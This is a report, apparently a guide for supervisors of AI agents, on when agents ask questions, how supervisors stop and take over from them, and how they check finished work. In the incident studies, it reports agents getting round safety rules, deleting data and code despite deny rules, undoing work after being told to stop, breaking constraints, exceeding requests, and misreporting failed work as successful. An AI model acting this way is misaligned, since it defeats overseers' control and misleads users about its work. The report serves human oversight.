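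The instructions that helped one product did little for the other. Codex improved when it was told that it must ask or fail, while Claude Code improved more when the researchers removed its permission to infer answers from existing code. A supervisor should therefore test an instruction about asking on the agent they use, for example by leaving an obvious gap in a small task.

These tasks are designed so that an agent must find every missing fact to pass. In ordinary work, some guesses turn out right and some wrong ones do little harm, but others can be dangerous. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), another blog post, describes a test with 2,208 versions of instructions for managing computer systems, many vague about the aim or the target. When the agents acted, they crossed at least one safety boundary in 55.8–67.8% of runs.

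### Asking too much

An agent that asks about everything will find the gaps, but it leaves much of the work to the supervisor. *HiL-Bench*, the benchmark behind the tests of Codex and Claude Code, therefore scores agents on the share of gaps they resolve and the share of their questions that are relevant. An agent that needs 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps scores only 14.5%.

In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), agents turned written briefs into settings for engineering design software. Letting the agents ask questions corrected all six remaining misreadings by the main model tested, but it also led to 45 questions about briefs that already contained everything needed. At $4.17 each, these unnecessary questions would cost about $188, or $31 for every misreading corrected. That is cheap if it prevents a faulty part, but not if the engineer would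 have noticed the misreading at once.

The researchers then allowed questions only about items the agent had marked as assumptions. This removed the unnecessary questions but lost three correct results, because the agent did not ask about assumptions it had marked. They suggest requiring the agent to resolve every assumption that would change the design, but they have not tested this.

*CONTRA* (2026) first searches broadly for possible questions, then keeps those whose answers would change the program. With a limit of five questions, it balanced asking necessary questions against avoiding unnecessary ones better than three other methods did, with all four models tested. The agent working on the customer list should likewise ask only if the answer could change how it treats a record.

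### Pausing at critical points

Developers can also train an agent to stop in particular situations. Microsoft's Fara-1.5 is a family of small models that operate a web browser. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, define a critical point as a step at which the agent should consult the user before acting. They classify each task by whether the user has authorized an irreversible action, given all the details of the task and supplied the necessary personal information. The eight combinations include these:

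| What the user has provided | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Neither permission nor details | "Please book me a flight" | Ask for the missing details, then for permission to submit |
| Details but no permission | A workshop registration with name, email, phone number and date | Fill in the form, then ask before submitting |
| Permission but not all details | A flight booking with permission to buy | Ask for the missing details, then submit |
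| Permission and details | A contact form with all information and an instruction to submit it | Submit without pausing |

The researchers trained Fara-1.5 on examples in which a stronger model attempted tasks on real and simulated websites while another model played the user. A language model checked whether each attempt paused where it should, and the researchers discarded attempts that were wrong, inefficient, or passed a critical point without the user's approval. The earlier model, Fara-7B, had learned never to pass critical points, so it could find a flight but not book one. Fara-1.5 can complete the booking once the user agrees.

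Awadallah and colleagues report that the new models stop at critical points about as often as Fara-7B but do not give the rate. Their main benchmarks do not measure how well the models ask, because the agent receives an automatic instruction to continue without crossing a critical point.

Unlike the rule for asking, critical points don't require the agent to estimate its own chance of error. But the agent must ask about a $5 purchase as well as a $5,000 one, unless the user has already given permission. A supervisor can reduce these pauses by authorizing small purchases in the briefing.

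### When to interrupt

The right moment for a question depends partly on the agent's work. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it at different points during the run. The agents could not ask, so the results measure only the value of the information. In one set of tasks that required various software tools, the chance of at least one success in three attempts was as follows:

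| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing data source |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the run | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Information about the goal is therefore much more useful at the start. Gulati and colleagues say that information about data sources keeps its value until about halfway through a run, but most of the benefit has gone by 30%. They also conclude that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but their figures contradict this. In one set of coding tasks, supplying a missing constraint after 90% of the run still raised success from 56% to 68%. Some of the groups were very small, so modest differences may be due to chance.

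Agents that could choose when to ask did so too late or not at all. In 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question coming 50% of the way through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. In ordinary use, Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

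An agent's questions can also interrupt the supervisor's other work. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke had people answer emails with and without interruptions. The interrupted participants finished sooner, with no measurable loss of quality, but reported more stress and frustration. Measuring only lost time may therefore understate the harm of an interruption. Adamczyk and Bailey found in *If Not Now, When?* (2004) that interruptions caused less annoyance and frustration between subtasks than in the middle of one. Neither finding appears to have been tested with questions from AI agents. An agent usually cannot see what its supervisor is doing, so a question it asks between its own subtasks may still interrupt the supervisor in the middle of one.

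Batching questions reduces the number of interruptions. Suppose the customer-list agent has 38 records with no date of birth. If each one interrupts the supervisor for five minutes, including 36 seconds to make the decision, the questions cost $158. In a single batch they cost about $23, or 60 cents each. If a wrong decision costs $20 and the supervisor never makes mistakes, the agent should include a record in the batch when its own chance of error is above 3%, compared with 21% for a separate interruption. However, supervisors may lose attention during a long batch, as they do during a long series of permission prompts.

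Batching makes sense only if the agent can continue without the answers. For the customer list, that gives the following schedule:

| Question | When to ask | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is each branch of a company a separate customer? | Before starting, with any other questions about the goal | The answer affects the whole job |
| Can two records with different surnames belong to one woman? | At the stop after 50 records, or at the first such pair if it comes later | One answer settles the later pairs |
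| What should happen to the 38 records with no date of birth? | In one batch, after the agent has compared all the records | No other record depends on them |
| May the cleaned copy replace the original list? | Immediately before the replacement | The supervisor can inspect the finished copy first |

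## Stopping the agent and taking over

An agent can ask for help only when it detects that it is unsure. When it makes a mistake without detecting it, the supervisor has to stop it and then either redirect it or finish the job by hand. Researchers call this a takeover. Most experiments on takeovers involve drivers, pilots and plant operators, who must act while the car, aircraft or plant keeps running. A supervisor can usually pause an AI agent, which makes a takeover somewhat easier, but the supervisor still has to find out what the agent has already done.

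### The steps of a takeover

A takeover has six steps. In this example, the customer-list agent has started to merge different branches of the same company:

| Step | What the supervisor does | Customer list |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees that something may be wrong | A merged record contains the addresses of two shops |
| Understand | Works out what the agent is doing | It is treating every branch of a company as one customer |
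| Decide | Chooses whether to stop it, redirect it or let it continue | The briefing forbids these merges, so it must stop |
| Stop | Prevents further actions | Presses the stop button |
| Establish the true state | Finds out which actions took effect | The agent has made 74 merges, three of them between branches |
| Resume | Continues from a known state, with the agent or by hand | Undoes the damage, corrects the briefing and restarts the agent |

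The agent keeps working during the supervisor's first four steps. Suppose the supervisor takes 20 seconds to notice the problem, 30 to understand it and 5 to stop the agent, and needs no extra time to decide. An agent that acts every five seconds takes 11 more actions in those 55 seconds.

A faster stop button would barely help, because stopping accounts for only one of the 11 actions. Noticing a fault can take far longer. If the supervisor checks every 22 minutes, the best interval in the earlier example, a fault goes unnoticed for 11 minutes on average, enough time for 132 actions.

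The supervisor can also save time by pausing the agent before working out the problem, so that the agent takes only five more actions instead of 11. Suppose each of the six avoided actions would have cost $6 on average, the expected cost of a $20 error with a 30% chance of being missed in the final review. If an unnecessary pause wastes two minutes of the supervisor's time, or $1.67, pausing first is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real problem is above about 5%.

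Drivers and pilots rarely have this choice, because a car cannot safely stop in a freeway lane and an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

### Out of the loop

People are out of the loop when they have lost the awareness or skill needed to step in, because the system has been doing the work. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, using a navigation task. An expert system, which is a program designed to imitate a specialist's decisions, could take over part or all of the task. When it failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working.

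Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. People watching a system decide can follow along without working out what the situation means, which they would have to do if they were making the decision themselves. If Endsley and Kiris are right, watching the screen more closely would only partly help.

Automation can also hide a developing problem. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 that nearly crashed into the Pacific in the 1980s. One engine was gradually failing, but the pilot was unaware because the autopilot compensated. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. An AI agent that retries failed commands or finds ways around them can likewise hide the first signs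 of trouble.

In other cases, people don't realize that they are already in control. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* mentions an Eastern Airlines crash in which the crew was concentrating on a red light in the cockpit. Nobody noticed that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending.

Kaber and Endsley also looked for a division of work that would keep people involved. Thirty students had to select and eliminate colored boxes before the boxes reached the center of a screen. The study tested ten ways of sharing this task with a computer. In some runs, the automation failed three times, and the students had to work entirely by hand for a minute. During normal operation, they did best when they made the decisions and the computer helped carry them out.

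However, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a 1999 paper on the same ten arrangements, found that taking people out of this last stage made recovery worse when the automation failed, even though that arrangement helped most in normal operation.

Researchers appear not to have measured how quickly supervisors of AI agents recover from an agent's failure, or whether supervisors who make some decisions themselves recover faster.

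### Whether more automation makes recovery harder

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend a general version of this trade-off in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They argue that more automation improves performance while the system works but worsens it when the system fails. This is called the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

Their main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, published in 2014 with Onnasch as lead author. It counted a system as more automated if it took over later stages of the work, such as choosing an action rather than analyzing information, or did more within a stage. Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and calculated rank correlations. A value of +1 means that every increase in automation went with better performance, and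 −1 means the opposite:

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after people had to resume the task by hand | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

In five of the nine experiments on resuming manual control, people performed worse with more automation. In one they performed better, and in three there was practically no relationship. Because the method used only ranks, the averages show how consistent the pattern was but not how much worse people performed.

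The researchers also examined six experiments that compared systems that only analyze information with systems that also choose an action. Automating the choice of action had a correlation of −0.90 with people's performance after they resumed manual control. But the figures for the individual experiments imply that only two of the six measured this performance, so the result is much less certain than it looks. If it holds, it is a concern for supervisors of AI agents, which choose most of their own actions.

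Most of the experiments used students, so it was unclear whether professionals doing realistic work would show the trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested this in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. Their workload and their performance during failures showed none of the expected effects.

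Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work. In an earlier exchange, they argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable, so researchers cannot use experiments on one to predict performance in the other.

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- A valve in the plant failed, but the computer support that the experiment varied kept working.
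- The measure of situation awareness asked which readings were important, not what their current values were.
- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real difference in performance.
- The experiment did not measure performance in routine conditions, so it could not compare the two halves of the trade-off.
- The crews' own ratings did suggest that they were further out of the loop with more automation.

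The small number of crews might explain why no difference in performance appeared, but not why situation awareness went up. The objection to the measure is more relevant to that increase, since an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.

The first objection matters most for AI agents because it separates two kinds of emergency. In the first, something else fails, such as the customer database, while the agent is working properly and can help find the cause. In the second, the agent has misunderstood the briefing, so the supervisor cannot rely on its help to the same extent. The nuclear experiment concerns the first kind and gives no reason to think that more automation makes such emergencies harder to handle. The 2014 evidence concerns the second, which is the kind that calls for a takeover.

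Automation can also fail through missing functions, accidental activation or deactivation, or a poor division of work or authority between people and machines, according to a classification by Skraaning and Jamieson in slides published by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF (2024). No single experiment covers all of these.

The dispute is unresolved for expert operators, and nobody appears to have tested the trade-off with AI agents. For now, it is safer to assume that a supervisor will find it hard to step in when a highly autonomous agent fails.

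### How long drivers need

Research on automated driving measures takeovers more precisely than research on most other systems. In *"Take over!"* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues had BMW employees ride in a simulated car that drove itself at 120 km/h while they worked on a distracting visual task. The researchers had told them that the system was flawless and would warn them if it needed help. After about 14 minutes, the car sounded a warning just as the vehicle ahead swerved and revealed an accident in their lane, either five or seven seconds away. A comparison group drove the same route by hand, without a warning sound.

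| Group | Drivers | First braking | First steering | Peak acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, 5 seconds | 15 | 2.1 s | 2.3 s | 6.8 m/s² |
| Automated, 7 seconds | 13 | 3.1 s | 3.7 s | 5.7 m/s² |
| By hand, 5 seconds | 5 | – | – | 2.9 m/s² |
| By hand, 7 seconds | 8 | – | – | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers who took over from the automation reached two to three times the acceleration of those who had been driving all along. Higher acceleration means harder braking or sharper steering, which can make a car unstable. Even with seven seconds to respond, drivers taking over maneuvered more violently than manual drivers with five. Only a minority of those who changed lanes looked over their shoulder, so many could have hit a car in their blind spot.

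Drivers with less warning reacted sooner, but Gold and colleagues conclude that they generally reacted worse. Three drivers in the five-second group stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. However, the difference in acceleration between the two automated groups was not statistically significant. The comparison with manual drivers is clearer, although it included only 13 of them.

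People take much longer to take over when nothing is urgent. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied drivers who could resume control at their own pace. Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* reports that the 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds in a simulator at 70 mph. Drivers with another task were slower and varied more.

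Stanton argued that designers must accommodate this full range instead of the average, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues cite a review in which the median takeover took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure. A time limit based on emergencies would therefore be too short for many ordinary handovers.

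A much larger body of evidence supports the same conclusion. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took over more slowly when they were holding a device or looking at another task, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had already practiced a takeover in the same experiment. Conditions with longer average takeover times also tended to have more variation between drivers.

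The operator in the Tempe crash was looking away, but a driver can also fail to act while watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), 76 people supervised a very reliable self-driving car on a test track. The researchers explained the system's limits, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. When a stationary car or a garbage bag appeared in the way, 21 of the 76 (28%) drove into it while looking at it. They had expected the car to deal with it and did not understand that they had to act.

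Newer research on partly automated cars is less clear about how drivers behave. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, while others did not. The meta-analysis covers workload and attention, so it cannot show how often takeovers end in crashes on public roads.

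The times from these experiments do not apply directly to AI agents, because reading a command takes longer than seeing an obstacle, and a paused agent can wait. But the variation between people is a reason to avoid countdowns. If an agent proceeded unless the supervisor objected within ten seconds, a supervisor as slow as the slowest driver would object too late. No study appears to have measured takeover times with AI agents or repeated Victor and colleagues' test with them. Some people who watched a browser agent noticed a problem and decided not to investigate, but it is unknown whether they expected the agent to correct itself.

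### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, described the sequence in its final report (2012). Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because the speed readings no longer agreed. The captain was resting, and the two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. The cockpit displays did not clearly show that the speed readings were the problem.

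One co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed until it stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The speed readings recovered after about a minute, but the crew never recognized the stall. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped because the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected the data. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so the correct action seemed like a mistake.

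*Human control of AI systems* compares the crash with the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where operators also could not identify the cause of a failure or work out how to resolve it. One accident cannot show how often this happens, and the co-pilots' lack of practice in flying by hand at that altitude also contributed. But the crash shows why a person who is handed control also needs to know why the system stopped, which information is still reliable and what condition everything is in. An AI agent that stops with only an error message leaves its supervisor in a similar position, although usually with more time to find these things out.

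### Thirty incidents with coding agents

The most detailed evidence on losing control of AI agents comes from Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*. The study analyzes 30 incidents that users of Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI had reported publicly by September 8, 2026. In each, the user had relied on some limit to the agent's behavior, and the limit that the software enforced turned out to be different. Yan distinguishes four kinds of gap:

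| Kind of gap | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The limit worked as built, but the user could not see what it covered or what enforced it | 17 | Safety rules loaded only when the agent opened files with one particular tool, so it could edit them by another route without the rules |
| The user treated a written instruction as an enforced limit | 5 | A user asked to see a list of old notes before the agent deleted them, and it deleted thousands of current ones |
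| The user did not know about a capability | 5 | The agent put the user's sign-in email address into the records of ten code changes |
| The user understood an enforced limit correctly, but it failed | 3 | The software listed 14 deny rules as active, yet the agent twice deleted a branch of the code |

Most of these users had therefore misjudged what a working control did, because the software did not show them. Such misjudgments matter in a takeover, when the supervisor has to predict what the agent can still do.

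None of the reports describes a user noticing the problem before the action began. Nine users noticed during the action and five noticed afterwards but before it had further effects. The other 16 noticed only after damage had occurred. Stepping in contained the problem fully in six incidents, partly in eight and not at all in eight. Five users did not try to intervene, and the outcome is unknown in the remaining three.

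These counts are not rates, because Yan used a purposive sample of incidents whose reports were detailed enough to reconstruct. A search found 1,161 candidates, and Yan made decisions on 106 of them. One researcher did all the coding, with suggestions from an AI assistant, and did not do a planned consistency check. Several reports describe the same technical fault, so the 30 incidents involve only 24 distinct problems.

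The selection also makes the finding about noticing less surprising. An incident had to involve an action or a change in the agent's controls with real consequences, so a user who spotted a problem early and prevented it would not normally appear in the sample. People also have little reason to report a stop that worked. The study shows how control can fail, but not that supervisors usually notice too late. It also does not compare more and less involved users, so it does not confirm the out-of-the-loop findings for AI agents.

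### Why stopping may not be enough

In one of Yan's cases, a Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing but then ran a command to reverse its changes, without checking whether this would destroy unsaved work. The user had wanted it to do nothing further, but it treated undoing its edits as part of stopping.

Stopping an agent sometimes leaves the cause of the problem in place. A user of Codex's desktop app stopped a process that had stalled while shortening the conversation, but the next message started it again. Another pressed "Continue" after a safety block, and the log recorded 15 identical terminations. A third user limited an hourly schedule to 17 runs and later counted 116, although this case rests on the user's own reading of the logs.

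A supervisor may also be unable to tell whether an action took effect. In one incident, part of the software reported an error after another part had completed the change, so the user tried again and created duplicate work. If the customer-list agent showed such an error after emailing a customer, trying again would send the customer a duplicate.

In other incidents, two records of the work disagreed. Several users resumed a task in the Codex app and saw the conversation jump back to an earlier point, although the later work was still on the disk. The app could not read a usage figure stored as a decimal (82.0), so it reused a record number that was already taken. A developer fixed the fault, but conversations that were already stuck stayed stuck, and some people edited the saved files by hand. After two restarts, another user found an old checkpoint with a "Continue" button but did not press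 it, because that might have repeated steps that had already had real effects.

Restoring a backup does not help if the backup contains the damage. In the case of the safety rules that did not load, the agent put an invisible character into a file. The user noticed only days later, after the corrupted file had reached the backups.

Finally, software can block a person trying to regain control. Some Codex users had authorized specific deletions and switched off approval prompts, but the software blocked the deletions with only the message "blocked by policy". A hidden setting had overridden the visible one, and because prompts were off, the users had no way to approve the action.

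### What a stop control should do

These cases suggest five requirements for a stop control:

| Requirement | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The harness blocks all further tool calls, including attempts to clean up | An agent that reverses its work without permission |
| The stop covers schedules, background programs and sub-agents | Work that continues after the main agent has stopped |
| Nothing restarts until the supervisor explicitly allows it | A new message that sets off the same process again |
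| The software lists which actions finished, which it canceled and which are uncertain | A false error message that hides a completed change |
| A repeated action cannot take effect twice | Duplicate emails, payments or records |

A stop button in the harness enforces a limit, whereas typing "stop" only gives the model another instruction. The supervisor should therefore use the button first, and can discuss the problem with the agent once it has stopped.

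An immediate stop can cause damage if it interrupts an action halfway. When the agent merges two customer records, it updates one and removes the other, and a stop between these steps could leave the list inconsistent. Databases solve this with transactions, which group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. The stop should either let a transaction finish or cancel it completely, and then report which happened.

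The list of completed actions should come from the execution log and, where possible, from a check of the results, because the log may record that the harness sent a command but not whether it worked. For example, if the connection broke while the agent was sending an email, the list should mark that action "uncertain", and the supervisor should check the sent folder before trying again.

Yan recommends several of these measures but describes them as requirements to test. No one appears to have compared different stop control designs in an experiment.

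### Handing the task back

A supervisor who has stopped the agent can resume its work, restore an earlier state or continue by hand. The software should show what each choice would do. Suppose the supervisor stops the customer-list agent after 412 records, having noticed that it merges branches. A useful handover, with invented entries, would contain the following:

| Information | Entry |
|---|---|
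| Why the agent stopped | The supervisor pressed the stop button during a merge |
| Completed work | 412 records checked and 73 merges confirmed in the working copy |
| Uncertain actions | One merge, which may not have been saved |
| Effects outside the working copy | None: the original list is unchanged and the agent contacted nobody |
| What "Continue" would do | Check the uncertain merge, then move on to record 413 |
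| What the supervisor can restore | The working copy as it was after record 350; the conversation would stay as it is |

The supervisor first checks the uncertain merge and finds that it was saved. A search for merged companies with more than one address turns up three wrong merges, the earliest at record 363. Undoing those three would be enough only if the search found every mistake. Restoring the copy from record 350 is safer because it removes any other mistakes made since then, and the agent needs to repeat only 62 records. The supervisor should still search the restored copy for merged branches, in case the fault began before that copy was made.

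Restoring the working copy does not change what the agent will do next, so the supervisor adds an example of two branches to the briefing and has the agent process ten records that include known branches. If the agent keeps the branches separate, it can continue with the rest of the list. If not, the supervisor can finish the remaining 650 records by hand in six and a half hours, at a cost of $325.

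If the agent had continued making wrong merges at the same rate, it would have made about 28 more. At $6 each after the final review, these would have cost about $168, compared with $8.33 for a takeover that takes ten minutes of the supervisor's time. Most of that saving depends on having a recent copy to restore. Keeping several older copies as well costs little and protects against damage that nobody notices for days.

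When the agent stops by itself, it must give the same information and also explain why it stopped and what it needs from the supervisor. It should then wait. If waiting would do harm, as when a half-finished change leaves a website unavailable, the briefing should specify a safe state that the agent can return to without asking, such as the last working version.

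## Checking the finished work

Once the agent has finished, the supervisor has to judge whether the result is good enough to use. The hardest problem is the silent defect, an error that no failed test or warning reveals. For example, if the agent merges a father's and son's records in a customer list, the list looks as tidy as a correct one.

### Programmers and silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how often people find such defects in an agent's code. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each used a coding agent for six short tasks, such as working out what members owed. The researchers controlled the agent's first attempt so that the code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the supplied tests fail in two, and had an error that the tests did not detect in the other two. Participants could read and edit the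 code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions explained that the supplied tests covered only basic functions.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix the silent defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect, so a supervisor's confidence is a poor guide to whether the work is correct.

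Tasks took an average of 10.8 minutes when participants fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Part of the difference is the time spent making the fix, so five more minutes of checking would not necessarily have found the missed defects. People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed.

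Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Results varied even more by defect. Participants fixed a billing error in nine of 12 cases but a scheduling error in only one of 12. The overall rate of 39% is an average for these six defects, not a general detection rate. One participant said that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more carefully if the stakes were high.

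### Where the checks failed

In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, and neither would a test with a canceled charge. But a charge followed by an equal refund should leave a balance of zero, so testing that case would expose the error. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got toward finding and fixing each silent defect:

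| Stage | Tasks that reached it | Why others went no further |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | 6 relied on the supplied tests alone |
| Checked in some other way | 65 | 23 made only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its code |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 | 5 examined the wrong risk |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 5 did not recognize what it meant |
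| Recognized the defect | 30 | 4 did not manage to fix it |
| Fixed the defect | 26 | – |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test, which brings the total to 28.

In more than half of the 43 failures, participants checked the work, but too generally to be likely to expose the error. After three tasks, the researchers showed all participants their results, and the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They went beyond the supplied tests about as often in both rounds (92% and 91%), but the share of tasks in which they recognized the defect rose from 31% to 54%. The improvement may be due to practice as well as feedback.

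Opening a few merged customer records to see whether they look tidy is a general check. In a targeted check, the supervisor takes a rule from the briefing and searches for records that would break it, such as merged companies with two addresses or merged people whose original records had different dates of birth.

### After a visible failure

Several participants said that an obvious failure had made them check later work more carefully. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) in tasks that immediately followed a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046) and remained so after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

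However, the 11 cases came from only six people. Participants fixed silent defects about equally often before (39%) and after (40%) the visible failure in each round. If the failure had made people more careful and the effect had then worn off, detection should have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%. A correct result might make people less careful than they were at the start, but six people are too few to establish that. The study suggests that a visible failure may briefly improve checking, but it doesn't show how long the improvement lasts.

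### Errors of omission and commission

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied two forms of automation bias. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite evidence against it. With the customer list, overlooking a duplicate that the agent did not merge would be an error of omission, and accepting a wrong merge would be an error of commission.

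*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed a simulated flying task with 100 events that needed a response. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The researchers had told the students that the aid could be wrong but that their gauges and map were always right.

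| Average result | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid therefore improved overall performance but caused errors that rarely occurred without it. Students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events when it announced 94%, so excessive trust in it doesn't fully explain these errors.

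In another experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person did not reduce the number of wrong instructions people followed or the number of events they missed, although the second person also had arithmetic problems to solve and so was not a dedicated checker. Adding the word "Verify" to each recommendation did not help either. Training that explained both kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions followed to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but did not reduce the number of missed events.

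In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and it may mean that careful pilots also tend to feel accountable. Still, the study suggests that making someone responsible for an agent's work does not ensure that they will check it. The effect of accountability on supervisors of AI agents appears to be untested.

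In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants often accepted defective code after the supplied tests passed. This is consistent with errors of omission, but no group checked the same code without seeing a passing result, so the study cannot show that the passing tests caused participants to miss the defects.

Evidence on errors of commission comes from studies of AI suggestions rather than agents. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Some only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to type the correct one. Those who had to type corrections accepted more wrong figures. People who were skeptical of AI found more errors. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

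Checking an agent's finished work closely resembles checking customer records. The supervisor should be able to flag a suspicious record with one keystroke and correct it later, so that finding an error does not immediately create more work.

### What goes wrong in real sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analyzed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes of misalignment, which they defined as a breakdown that became visible when the developer objected to or corrected what the agent had done. Two experts checked 200 of the episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. One episode could take several forms:

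| Form of misalignment | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread the request | 27.0% | Built endless scrolling instead of separate pages |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Claimed that a deployment had succeeded when it had not |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Broke a feature that used to work |
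| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Blamed stored data for a fault in one file |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | Treated a question as permission to change the code |
| Made an error in running a command | 2.9% | Used the wrong file path |

In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as the deletion of unsaved work. The logs showed a resolution in only 1,504 episodes. In 91.5% of those, the agent corrected the problem after the developer objected, in 5.5% the developer took over, and in 3.0% the agent corrected the problem on its own.

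These figures describe only the problems that developers noticed and mentioned. The analysis did not count mistakes that an agent fixed before anyone objected, so the 3.0% probably understates how often agents correct themselves. Defects that nobody found are also missing, and some may have caused serious damage later. The severity ratings were the least reliable part of the analysis, since the model agreed with the experts' final rating in only 64% of the cases they checked. More than a quarter of the sessions came from SWE-chat, which the study of incomplete self-reports also used, so the two studies are not independent.

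The analysis still helps in deciding what to check. The two most common problems, breaking a constraint and misreading the request, can both occur in work that runs without errors, so the supervisor has to compare the result with the briefing as well as test whether it works. Over the period studied, episodes of misalignment became less frequent per developer message, but broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them.

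### When a full review pays

The full review of the customer list costs $167. If the list has 20 errors that cost $20 each, or $400 in total, the review must catch more than about 42% of them to save more than it costs. A review that caught 39% of the errors, as in *Looks Fine to Me*, would cost about $9 more than it saved. If each error cost $100, catching just over 8% would be enough.

The supervisor can estimate d by planting known errors in a copy of the list and counting how many the reviewer finds. Ten planted errors are too few, because if the reviewer finds seven, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. If the reviewer finds 21 of 30, the range is about 51% to 85%, entirely above the break-even point. The 30 extra records take six minutes to read, and the supervisor must remove the planted errors afterwards. The agent's own errors may be harder to spot than the planted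 ones.

### How large a sample to check

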